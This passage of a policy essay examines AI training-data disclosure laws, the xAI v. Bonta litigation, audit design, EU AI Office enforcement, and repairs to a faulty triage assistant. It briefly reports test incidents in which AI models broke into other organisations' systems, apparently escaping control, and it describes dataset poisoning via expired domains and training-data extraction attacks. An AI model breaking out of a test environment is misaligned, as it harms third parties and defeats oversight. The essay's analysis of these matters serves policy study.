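Many of the people who need the information aren't A's customers. A loses no sales by not telling the author whether it used her book. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief supporting California, adds the example of parents who want to know whether a chatbot was trained on datasets known to contain child sexual abuse images.

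MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports researchers' view that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data. Without that information, for example, evaluators may not know that a model has already seen the test questions.

Disclosure also makes other laws easier to enforce. Copyright and privacy law already give people rights, but people can do little to enforce them if they can't find out that a company has violated them. This is probably the best argument for a mandate, because it doesn't depend on ordinary users reading the disclosures, and one lawyer or journalist who reads them may be enough.

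### What disclosure can cost

A public list of sources can also help attackers. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that for about $60 someone could have bought enough expired web domains to control 0.01 percent of a well-known image dataset. The new owner of a domain can replace its original pictures with any others. If A publishes its 200,000 most-scraped domains, as the EU form requires, an attacker could look for those about to expire. The danger seems real but manageable, since the list describes a crawl that has already finished and A can check for changes of ownership before the next one.

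Lawsuits are harder to judge. If A broke the law, the disclosure was supposed to make a lawsuit possible. But if A did nothing wrong, it still has to pay lawyers to prove it, and a vague admission that the data "may" include copyrighted works could attract claims from people whose works A never used.

Disclosure may also achieve nothing if the duty is loosely worded. Companies can satisfy such a duty with a page of generalities, as several have done in California, and legislators can then say they have dealt with the problem. The burden is also proportionally heavier for small firms, because writing a summary takes about as long for a small model as for a large one.

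### Evidence from other industries

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies for their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). As Shen and colleagues summarise, public disclosures often failed or backfired because the information was poor or companies found loopholes, while successful policies fitted into what people already did. For disclosure to work, users have to notice the information, understand it and choose differently because of it. The company then has to notice the lost business and decide that improving is worth the cost. If half of the users who reach each of the first three steps complete it, only one in eight will choose differently.

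Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that mandated disclosure mostly fails, that simplifying the forms rarely helps because the choices themselves are complicated, and that each new form leaves people less attention for the others. Legislators keep passing disclosure laws because they cost the public budget almost nothing. Many of the book's examples come from mortgages, medical consent and other transactions in which ordinary people face long documents. The argument therefore applies very well to the triage patient, who won't read a training-data summary while having chest pain, but much less well to company B's engineers, whose job includes reading documentation.

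Restaurant hygiene grades used to be the standard success story for disclosure, but the main evidence that they protected health, a fall in food-borne illness, did not hold up. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display a letter grade from their latest inspection. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the evidence. A huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, which made the later years look good by comparison, and nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same improvement.

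Food labels have a better record, though mostly because of what manufacturers did. Siyi Shangguan and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2019 and found that labelling cut people's energy intake by about 7 percent, while manufacturers cut the artificial trans fat in their products by about 64 percent. Only a few studies covered trans fat, and some governments were restricting it at the time, so labels can't account for the whole reduction. But they probably helped, because trans fat content was a single number that shoppers could compare across brands, and a manufacturer that didn't want to print a bad number could change the recipe, even if few shoppers looked.

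This suggests testing an AI disclosure rule by asking whether the company would be embarrassed by the answer and could do something about it. "The assistant missed 12 percent of heart attacks in women and 5 percent in men" passes easily. No company would be embarrassed to publish "Our data include publicly available text", so that answer fails. Someone independent also needs to check the number, as county inspectors did for restaurants.

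### xAI's case against California

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending enforcement while the case continues, and made three constitutional claims.

**Trade secrets.** The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). According to LawAI, a think tank, a trade secret must be secret and must be valuable because it is secret. AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims that its data sources, the size of its datasets and its data-cleaning methods are trade secrets. A rival that learned of a source it lacked would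 acquire the data, and xAI would lose its advantage.

The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. xAI argues that California is forcing it to talk about how it builds its models, partly to influence the views those models express. It bases the claim about motive on supporters' hopes that the bill would expose biased data.

The law defines neither "high-level" nor "dataset". According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI asked whether it could just name "the Internet" as a source or would have to list particular websites.

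California replies that the summaries are ordinary product information and help people compare systems and work out where biases or limitations might come from (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The state's lawyers also say that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret it would have to publish.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He found the law probably clear enough, since it lists topics after the phrase "high-level summary" and xAI used the word "dataset" without trouble throughout its own complaint. The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he found the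 free speech question much closer. He rejected the claim about influencing views because nothing in the statute regulates a model's output, and he saw nothing political in a consumer wanting to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. But he wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning, since evidence at trial might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

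xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and three judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remains in force. The judges are deciding only whether to suspend the law for now, but they can hardly do that without choosing a legal standard, and other courts will probably follow their choice.

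### The three levels of scrutiny

American judges review a law that compels speech under one of three levels of scrutiny. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* how much depends on which level a court chooses.

| Level | Where courts use it | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (*Zauderer*) | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable link to a substantial public interest, and no undue burden | The law survives |
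| Intermediate (*Central Hudson*) | Other commercial speech | The law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Depends on the evidence |
| Strict | Most other laws that dictate what someone must say | A compelling interest and a law fitted tightly to it | The law fails |

The lenient test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised "no win, no fee" without mentioning that losing clients might owe court costs. xAI says the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertisements. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answers that the Ninth Circuit has repeatedly applied it more widely, for example to a local rule on warnings about cell-phone radiation. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group, also favours a relaxed standard in its brief, which it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Judge Bernal chose the intermediate level.

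The same appeals court gave a strong hint nine days before the xAI hearing, in a case about California's climate laws. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the ruling a partial victory for the business groups that had sued. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), California may require a company to report its own emissions and those from the energy it buys. The judges treated these reports as commercial speech and applied the intermediate test. California probably may not require reports on emissions by suppliers and customers, because these concern other people's conduct and rest on estimates. It probably may not require reports on future climate-related financial risk either, because these call for predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.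 The judges applied strict scrutiny to both of these requirements.

Most of AB 2013 resembles the part that survived, because it requires facts about a developer's own past conduct, such as how much data it used and when it collected them. The resemblance is a little weaker for the duty to name the "sources or owners" of datasets, because a developer may know no more about who owns 15 billion web pages than a carmaker knows about its suppliers' emissions.

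The laws on frontier models seem more open to legal challenge. A summary of A's catastrophic-risk assessment contains predictions about an uncertain future, as the climate-risk reports did, whereas a release date is a plain fact. California could answer that A is describing tests of its own product and that preventing mass deaths is a more compelling interest than informing investors. But if the judges in xAI's case go further than those in the climate case and apply strict scrutiny to AB 2013, the public-disclosure duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law would all be at risk. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation who thinks xAI's chance of winning is "probably pretty low". It adds that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a better basis for suing, and for delaying laws while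 the cases proceed.

xAI wants more than a win over California. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) urged the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain their prices. It argued that the more relaxed tests should not apply at all when a company isn't otherwise speaking. Otherwise, it warned, states could make Rolex explain who gets to buy a sought-after watch, or Goldman Sachs reveal how many hours its junior bankers work.

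That worry is fair, and Judge Forrest had much the same one. The intermediate test already contains a reasonable answer, provided judges apply it seriously. The state must name a real decision that the fact would help someone make, and must require no more disclosure than that decision needs. Hospital C can point to such a decision when it asks for error rates. Curiosity about a company wouldn't be enough, as Judge Bernal said.

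Requiring more detail in training-data summaries makes it easier for California to show that they help people, but it also strengthens xAI's claim to have lost a trade secret. The state can avoid this conflict by requiring detail about facts that matter to the public but are worth little to rivals.

Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly suggest that legislators ask for facts rather than judgments, connect those facts to a product that people use, and avoid the government's own framing of contested questions. Requiring B to publish its error rates for women and men would follow this advice, but requiring it to discuss whether its assistant is biased would not.

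### Which secrets are worth protecting

xAI treats all information about its datasets as valuable, but the value varies enormously. Nobody gains an edge by learning that A used Common Crawl, since everyone does. A little-known website is different, because a rival could scrape it next week. If A has an exclusive contract with a source, rivals can't copy the data even if they know the name. xAI's own examples of less obvious sources of legal data are Justia and the Government Publishing Office, which any American lawyer could have suggested.

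The total amount of data isn't much use to a rival either. A rival that learns A used 15 trillion tokens rather than 12 trillion still doesn't know which ones. The exact mix is far more valuable. Suppose A's engineers tried 100 mixes, each on a small model that took 1 percent of the final run's computing. The search then used as much computing as the final run, and a rival that knew the mix could skip it. Filter settings are valuable for the same reason.

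Keeping quiet about whether it used pirated books or medical records is valuable to a developer mainly because the answer might get it sued. Trade-secret law is meant to protect a company's advantage over competitors, not to help it avoid lawsuits.

| Fact | Value to a rival | Who else needs it | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known public datasets | Almost none | Authors, researchers | Publish names and versions |
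| Little-known or private sources | High, until rivals find them | Authors, regulators | Regulator at once, public after a delay |
| Total amount of data | Low | Company B, regulators | Publish a range |
| Exact mix and filter settings | High | Researchers, regulators | Regulator and vetted researchers |
| Use of pirated works or personal records | Little | Authors, patients | Publish |
| Error rates by sex and age | Little | Hospital C, patients | Publish |

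Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their training data summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepts those as sufficient, xAI would have to show why its own summary would reveal more than theirs. xAI posted a limited summary as a precaution. It says this summary reveals no trade secrets, but it fears that the state will ask for more.

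Supporters of AB 2013 compare the summary with an ingredient label, but that comparison partly works against them. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each tobacco brand, ruling that it took the companies' trade secrets. xAI cites that ruling, though it doesn't bind the Ninth Circuit. The Massachusetts law required brand-by-brand lists in order of quantity, which are closer to A's exact mix than to anything in OpenAI's summary.

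### Ways to protect them

Reporting ranges instead of exact figures is the simplest way to protect trade secrets, but the EU's top range has no upper limit. Ranges that each span a factor of three, such as 10 to 30 trillion tokens, would give readers more information and reveal almost nothing useful to rivals.

Delaying disclosure works for secrets that soon lose their value. AI developers replace their models so quickly that a two-year-old recipe is probably worth little, so A could publish its lesser-known sources a year or two after release. The delay would hurt the author, because US law generally gives her three years to sue for copyright infringement. Many courts count from when she could have discovered the copying, but she may have to argue over that date. A lookup service for individual works would solve her problem without the wait.

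Disclosing facts only to a regulator keeps them from rivals but also prevents public scrutiny. It may also be easier to defend in court, since xAI itself tells the appeals court that a report to the government differs from a public disclosure. SB 53 lets the developer decide what to redact. Under Oregon's drug-price law, companies report to a state agency, which publishes the information unless it is a confidential trade secret. Oregon's method seems better because someone other than the company decides what counts as a secret, although it needs officials who can tell an ordinary web source from a valuable one.

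Vetted researchers could examine material that no regulator has time to study. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a way to get data from the largest online platforms. Researchers studying A's training data might work on A's own computers and take away only results, such as the share of medical text written by women. A shouldn't choose the researchers or approve what they publish, because it could then influence whether unfavourable findings become public.

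A disclosure rule is more likely to count as a taking of property if the company could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. Sokhansanj thinks xAI's claim could be stronger because AB 2013 also covers systems released before it passed. A rule limited to future models would be easier to defend, but it would leave out the older datasets, which probably contain much of the pirated material.

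### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates concern the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as the triage assistant, and date from the 2021 draft. A study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, estimated that full compliance for a €170,000 system would cost €29,277 a year, or 17 percent of the system's cost. Most of that was for accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Documentation and record-keeping came to €4,390 and providing information to users to €3,627, so the transparency duties were together less than 5 percent of the system's cost. These figures are for a company that was doing none of this already. The Commission assumed that many companies were already doing some of it, and used a total of €6,000 to €7,000.

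The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives funding from technology companies, drew much more alarming estimates from the same study. It calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Most of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality management system, which some companies already have. CEPS researchers objected that the Center had applied their worst-case percentage far too widely to reach the €31 billion total. The Commission also had a reason to prefer a low estimate because it was promoting the law, but its assumption about existing practice seems more realistic for any company that sells software to hospitals.

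As a rough calculation of the cost of a training-data summary, suppose two employees who each cost Company A $200,000 a year spend three months on it, for a total of $100,000. At $2 per chip-hour, training A's model for 33,000 chip-weeks cost about $11 million, so the summary adds less than 1 percent. Company B's fine-tuning took one fifteen-hundredth as much computing, or about $7,400 worth. If one employee at the same salary spends two weeks on B's summary, the summary costs slightly more than the fine-tuning.

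B's true costs are much higher than that, because it had to obtain the medical conversations and test the assistant. But a flat duty burdens small developers more, and it could be absurd for hobbyists. A drafter can deal with this by letting anyone who modifies a model link to the original developer's summary and describe only the new data, as the federal bill would allow. Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake for medical products, since a small firm's triage assistant can miss a heart attack as easily as a large one's.

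Some in the industry would prefer much shorter disclosures. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, has proposed a "model facts" label listing basic information such as who built a model, when they released it, what it is for and which languages it handles. Almost any developer could fill this in within an hour, and even a fairly hostile court would probably uphold the requirement. But hospital C would learn very little from the label that it couldn't find on A's website.

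In 2020 Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University published a one-page "Model Facts" label for a system that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in hospital patients. It described how well the system performed, how doctors should use it and when they shouldn't. A similar label for the triage assistant, with error rates for women and men near the top, would be more useful to hospital C than a complete list of A's 200,000 domains.

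## Checking disclosures and enforcing the rules

A label with the triage assistant's error rates helps hospital C only if the rates are accurate. C can check them over time against its own patients' outcomes, but it has nothing to compare company A's statements about training data with. Anyone who wants to check those statements has to test the model, get access to A's records, or find someone who knows what A did.

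### What the model alone can show

The simplest test is extraction, in which a tester gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it continues word for word. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 and got ChatGPT to print more than 10,000 passages from its training data, mainly by asking it to repeat a single word forever. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model the same size as A's, had memorised about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. It could reproduce very little of most other books they tested. People have copied and quoted Harry Potter all over the web, which probably isn't true of our author's novel.

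Membership inference is a test for passages that the model won't recite. When a model reads a passage, it gives each possible next token a probability. Training raises these probabilities for the text the model learned from, so the tester looks for text that surprises the model unusually little. The usual measure of surprise is the loss:

loss = −(average of the natural logarithms of the probabilities of the actual tokens)

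Testers can check whether a model was trained on a page of a book by measuring its loss, which falls as the model gives the page's tokens higher probabilities. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.20, the loss is 1.61. If it gives every token 0.25, the loss is 1.39. The lower loss might mean that the model was trained on the page, or only that the page is easy to predict, as a legal disclaimer would be. Testers therefore compare the loss with that of another model that wasn't trained on the page. The best methods train many models, some with the page and some without. The tester then chooses a cutoff and counts every page that scores below it as training data. A higher cutoff identifies more of the pages used in training, but also wrongly flags more that weren't.

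Researchers often score a test for detecting training data by the chance that it ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. Michael Duan and colleagues (2024) tried five methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose training data is public, so they could check the results. Most scores were below 0.6. They point out that large models are trained on most passages only about once, and that a lot of unseen text overlaps with the training data.

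Some earlier results looked much better. Weijia Shi and colleagues reported a score of 0.88 for copyrighted books in 2023, but the unseen books in that test were newer than the model, so a method could do well just by telling old books from new ones. Debeshee Das and colleagues (2024) showed how serious this problem was by building simple classifiers that beat the published methods on eight test datasets without ever consulting a model.

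A more expensive test helps a little. Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained many comparison models with up to a billion parameters and still scored below 0.7 in realistic conditions. Nobody is likely to do the same for A's model, since each comparison model would cost about $11 million to train.

Suppose the author has a test that catches 20 percent of the books A used and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, which is generous given these results. She initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A used her book. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls only to 45 percent, because the test misses four out of five books that A used. If the test flags her book, the chance rises to 95 percent. If the chance had started at 1 percent, a positive result would raise it to only 17 percent.

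Someone testing whether a model was trained on a particular work may not be able to run the test, because many online services don't reveal the token probabilities it needs. Jie Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that even a positive result can't prove that the model was trained on the work. Measuring how often the test is wrong would require a copy of the model trained without that work, which only the developer could make.

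Their alternative is to plant evidence in advance. The author picks one random sentence out of a million similar ones and puts it in her book. If A's model then assigns that sentence a higher probability than nearly all the others, she can calculate the odds of a coincidence. In practice, the sentence has to appear very often in the training data. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues (2024) hid such sentences, called traps, in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Traps repeated 100 times were undetectable, and long ones repeated 1,000 times gave a score of 0.75. No novelist would print a sentence 1,000 times in a book, and A's software for removing duplicates might well delete it.

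### What takes records or an insider

| Claim by company A | Model alone | Data and records | Other people who might know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We did not use this book" | Extraction can sometimes disprove it, but no test can confirm it | A search of the corpus | Staff who obtained the data |
| "We used 15 trillion tokens" | No | A count | The cloud company, which knows the chip time |
| "Our crawler obeys opt-outs" | No | Crawler logs | Website owners, whose servers record visits |
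| "We filter for quality" | Hints at most | Filter code and scores | Engineers who chose the settings |
| "We pay labellers fairly" | No | Contracts and payments | The labellers |
| "The model scores 90 percent on medical questions" | Yes, by repeating the test | Test logs, and a search for leaked questions | Staff who know of tests that A didn't publish |

An auditor can learn much more from training records than from the model itself, provided the records describe the training that really took place. A developer could train a model on pirated books, then remove them from the corpus it shows the auditor. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to detect this. The developer saves copies of the model at many points during training and commits to hashes of its data. An auditor then picks a few stretches of training at random, repeats them with the declared data,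 and checks whether each result matches the next saved copy.

Repeating 1 percent of A's training would cost about $110,000, which a regulator could afford. This method should expose a developer that hid a large part of its data. It wouldn't help the author, because her book makes up less than a hundred-millionth of the corpus. The auditor would probably not repeat the part of training that used the book. Even if the auditor did, computer chips introduce small differences between runs that would hide the book's effect.

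Internal messages that became public in the copyright case Kadrey v. Meta showed employees discussing their unease about downloading pirated books. No dataset or test of a Llama model could have revealed this. To learn such facts, an author depends on a lawsuit or a whistleblower. People who work with a developer can report violations securely through the AI Office's online tool, as the European Commission announced in July. The office's separate complaint tool is open to anyone but covers providers of the AI systems that the office supervises. It isn't clear that either tool covers an author whose only complaint is about A's training-data summary.

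### Outside audits

An audit lets someone examine a company's records without revealing them to its rivals. The audit's value depends on who picks the auditor, what the auditor can see, and what the public learns.

| Audit or test | Who picks the auditor | Access | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring tools | Employer | Usually selection figures, not the vendor's model | Summary of results |
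| Illinois frontier law, from 2028 | Developer | Unredacted safety documents | Redacted report |
| EU code, outside testing of systemic-risk models | Developer | The model, and enough information to test it | A summary, only if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| EU Digital Services Act, largest platforms | Platform | Data, premises and staff | Redacted report |
| Evaluation by the AI Office | AI Office | The model, including source code if needed | Nothing automatically |

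In four of these five, the company picks the auditor and normally pays it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, gives good reason to worry about this. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings checked again. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when it was over, and the factories then polluted less.

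Measuring smoke is easier than judging a safety framework. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the choice of auditor alone. Still, nothing about the experiment seems specific to factories. Illinois could let developers pay into a fund and have its emergency management agency assign the auditors, which would cost the companies no more than hiring their own.

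Access matters about as much. An auditor who can only type questions into A's chatbot knows little more than the author does. An auditor who has the model's parameters can test it without the chatbot's filters, as company B might receive it. To check the triage assistant, an auditor would also need hospital C's logs and the patients' later diagnoses, which A doesn't have. A good audit report would list what the auditor asked for and didn't get, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a clean result came from a thorough audit or a shallow one.

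The newest promise of audits in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which are the standards to audit against, aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after that deadline. A company that misses the December deadline won't be breaking the law. But the accord covers Meta, which refused to sign the EU code, and it takes effect a year before the Illinois audits.

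### The AI Office's powers, from letters to fines

The AI Office doesn't have to rely on an auditor that A has chosen. The AI Act gives it a series of powers over developers of general-purpose models, and it will normally use them in this order:

1. **Request for information.** The office asks for documents or answers by a deadline. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. A false or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.
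2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model. It can demand access through the developer's online service or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work.
3. **Required measures.** The Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict the model's supply or have it withdrawn. A developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
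4. **Fines.** The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, mishandling a request, refusing access or ignoring a required measure. It must first send its preliminary findings and let the company respond.

A panel of 60 independent experts can speed up enforcement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model. The alert lets the Commission request information, evaluate the model and ask for measures, and may lead it to move the model into the systemic-risk tier.

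The biggest change since August is that the Commission can compel developers to give it access to their models. Earlier in the year it had to negotiate. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered access to a new model, while Anthropic was still under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would get access, if needed, once its powers began.

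The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore owe up to €60 million. Below a turnover of €500 million the fixed amount is higher, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory owe three-quarters of its turnover. This is very unlikely, because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

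For A, €60 million is several times what it spent on training the model and far more than the roughly $100,000 it would save by not writing a summary. The risk might still be worth taking if an honest summary would expose A to a copyright settlement like Anthropic's, which was $1.5 billion.

Daily penalties would put more pressure on a company that delays. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a US Senate bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, the penalty for one violation would reach $60 million after 240 days.

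The EU already has daily penalties for some AI systems, but not for models themselves. The Digital Omnibus allowed the Commission to inspect companies, accept binding commitments and impose daily penalties in relation to systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot that A sold under its own name or an AI feature of a very large online platform. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission planned to adopt these procedural rules by the end of 2026.

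### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its powers about three weeks after it got them, though published accounts disagree on the exact date. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler dates the letters requesting information to 24 August 2026. As a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, he is well placed to know. Two news reports from 26 August are consistent with that date. In one of them, Euractiv wrote that the Commission used its powers "this week".

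Mills instead says the Commission sent the requests on 1 September, but that was probably the day it officially announced them. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing that day, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) carried a statement by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology. The letters therefore almost certainly went out in the week of 24 August.

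The requests had two tracks. On the safety track, the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect a model from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every developer received these questions, because some had already been in close contact with the office.

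The copyright and transparency track was wider. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, including some developers that had not published a training-data summary and some that had not answered informal questions. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them, so outsiders can't tell which of them are on the AI Accountability Lab's list of missing summaries.

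The AI Office then sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to an official quoted by Euronext. Citing a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that they also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control the same day, according to the European Commission.

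By late November the Commission had asked both companies for additional information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

As of 6 December 2026, there had been no public evaluation, order or fine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but so far a developer that answers promptly but vaguely has faced no known penalty.

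### Whether the AI Office can verify the answers

In November the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell also signed it. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories want the Commission to follow up its requests with every further step the Act allows, including fines. They also argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, so the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

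A developer's own test results can mislead if regulators don't check them. If a developer reports that its model refused 99 percent of dangerous requests, the AI Office can file the figure or repeat the test, but only repeating the test would show whether the developer had picked easy questions.

The office needs staff to repeat tests. Before the office got its powers, Agence Europe reported that about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. If each works 220 days a year, together they have 8,800 working days. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, which would leave about 114 working days per model. That is enough time to read the documents and repeat a few important tests, but not to rebuild a developer's whole evaluation. The estimate also assumes that the 40 do nothing else, but they have incidents to investigate and rules to draft. The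 scientific panel and hired experts can help, but the people best able to test these models are scarce and the companies pay them far more.

The office should probably focus on claims that are easier to check than to fake. It can compare the training compute a developer reports with the cloud company's records, and rerun a small random selection of the published tests. A developer that doesn't know which claims the office will check has a reason to make all of them accurate.

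It is also unclear how far the Act reaches, and more staff won't settle that. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The lawyers Constantin cites think this exemption covers the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, since both happened during tests. But Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

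The text of the Act partly supports each side. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. That wording would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But the exemption is broad. It leaves out only "testing in real world conditions", and a test that reaches real systems because a model escaped is not clearly that kind of test. The Commission's position looks stronger if the model was already on the EU market when the company tested it, and weak if the company had never released it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, probably years from now.

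The copyright track doesn't have this problem, because anyone can see whether a developer has published its training-data summary. If the Commission wants an early fine that courts would uphold, it would have a much easier case against a developer that released a new model after August 2025, published no summary and ignored the letter than against OpenAI or Anthropic.

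## Correcting or withdrawing a faulty system or dataset

If the triage assistant really does underrate chest pain in women, someone has to fix it or take it out of use. An AI system is faulty if it fails at its intended purpose, breaks the law, or endangers people who use it as instructed. A dataset is faulty if its owner may not lawfully hold or use some of the material in it, or if it lacks material that the model needs. The same dangerous advice could have any of four sources:

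| Source of the fault | Example | Who can repair it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A's quality filter removed most patient forums | A | Add the missing text and train further |
| Model | A's later training rewarded reassuring answers | A | Return to an earlier version, then redo the later training |
| B's product | B's instructions discourage "unnecessary" emergency visits | B | Rewrite the instructions |
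| C's use | C cancelled the nurse checks that B's instructions require | C | Restore the checks or switch the assistant off |

B can narrow down the source of the error by sending the same messages to A's original model, to B's fine-tuned version without the instructions, and to the finished assistant. If A's original model already makes the error, the fault probably lies with A. Only A can then tell whether the data or the later training caused the error, and only if A kept its records and earlier versions of the model.

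Latham & Watkins explain that once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider that finds or suspects that its system doesn't comply must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. B therefore has to act even if A's model caused the fault. A has to document its model, but the Act doesn't require A to make it good at triage. If A won't retrain the model, B must work around the error, switch to another developer's model or withdraw the assistant.

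### The steps of a repair

B can protect patients before it knows the cause. Within hours it could make the assistant tell everyone with chest pain to call an emergency number. Only two of the 40 women who ask hospital C's assistant about chest pain each month are having a heart attack, so up to 38 would get alarming advice they didn't need. That is acceptable for a few weeks, but after that the assistant would be no more useful for chest pain than a notice with the same advice.

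The quickest full repair is a rollback, which replaces the current version with an earlier one. It works only if an update introduced the fault. If A filtered out the patient forums before the main training run, every version has the fault, and A must train the model on the patients' accounts it left out. At the prices assumed earlier, training on another 10 billion tokens would cost about $7,400 in computing, compared with $11 million to retrain from scratch. The cheaper option might not fully fix the fault, and it could make the model worse at something else.

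B must then tell its customers which versions were affected and when they were in use. A software update does not help patients who have already received the assistant's advice to wait, so hospital C needs the dates to search its logs for these patients and call them.

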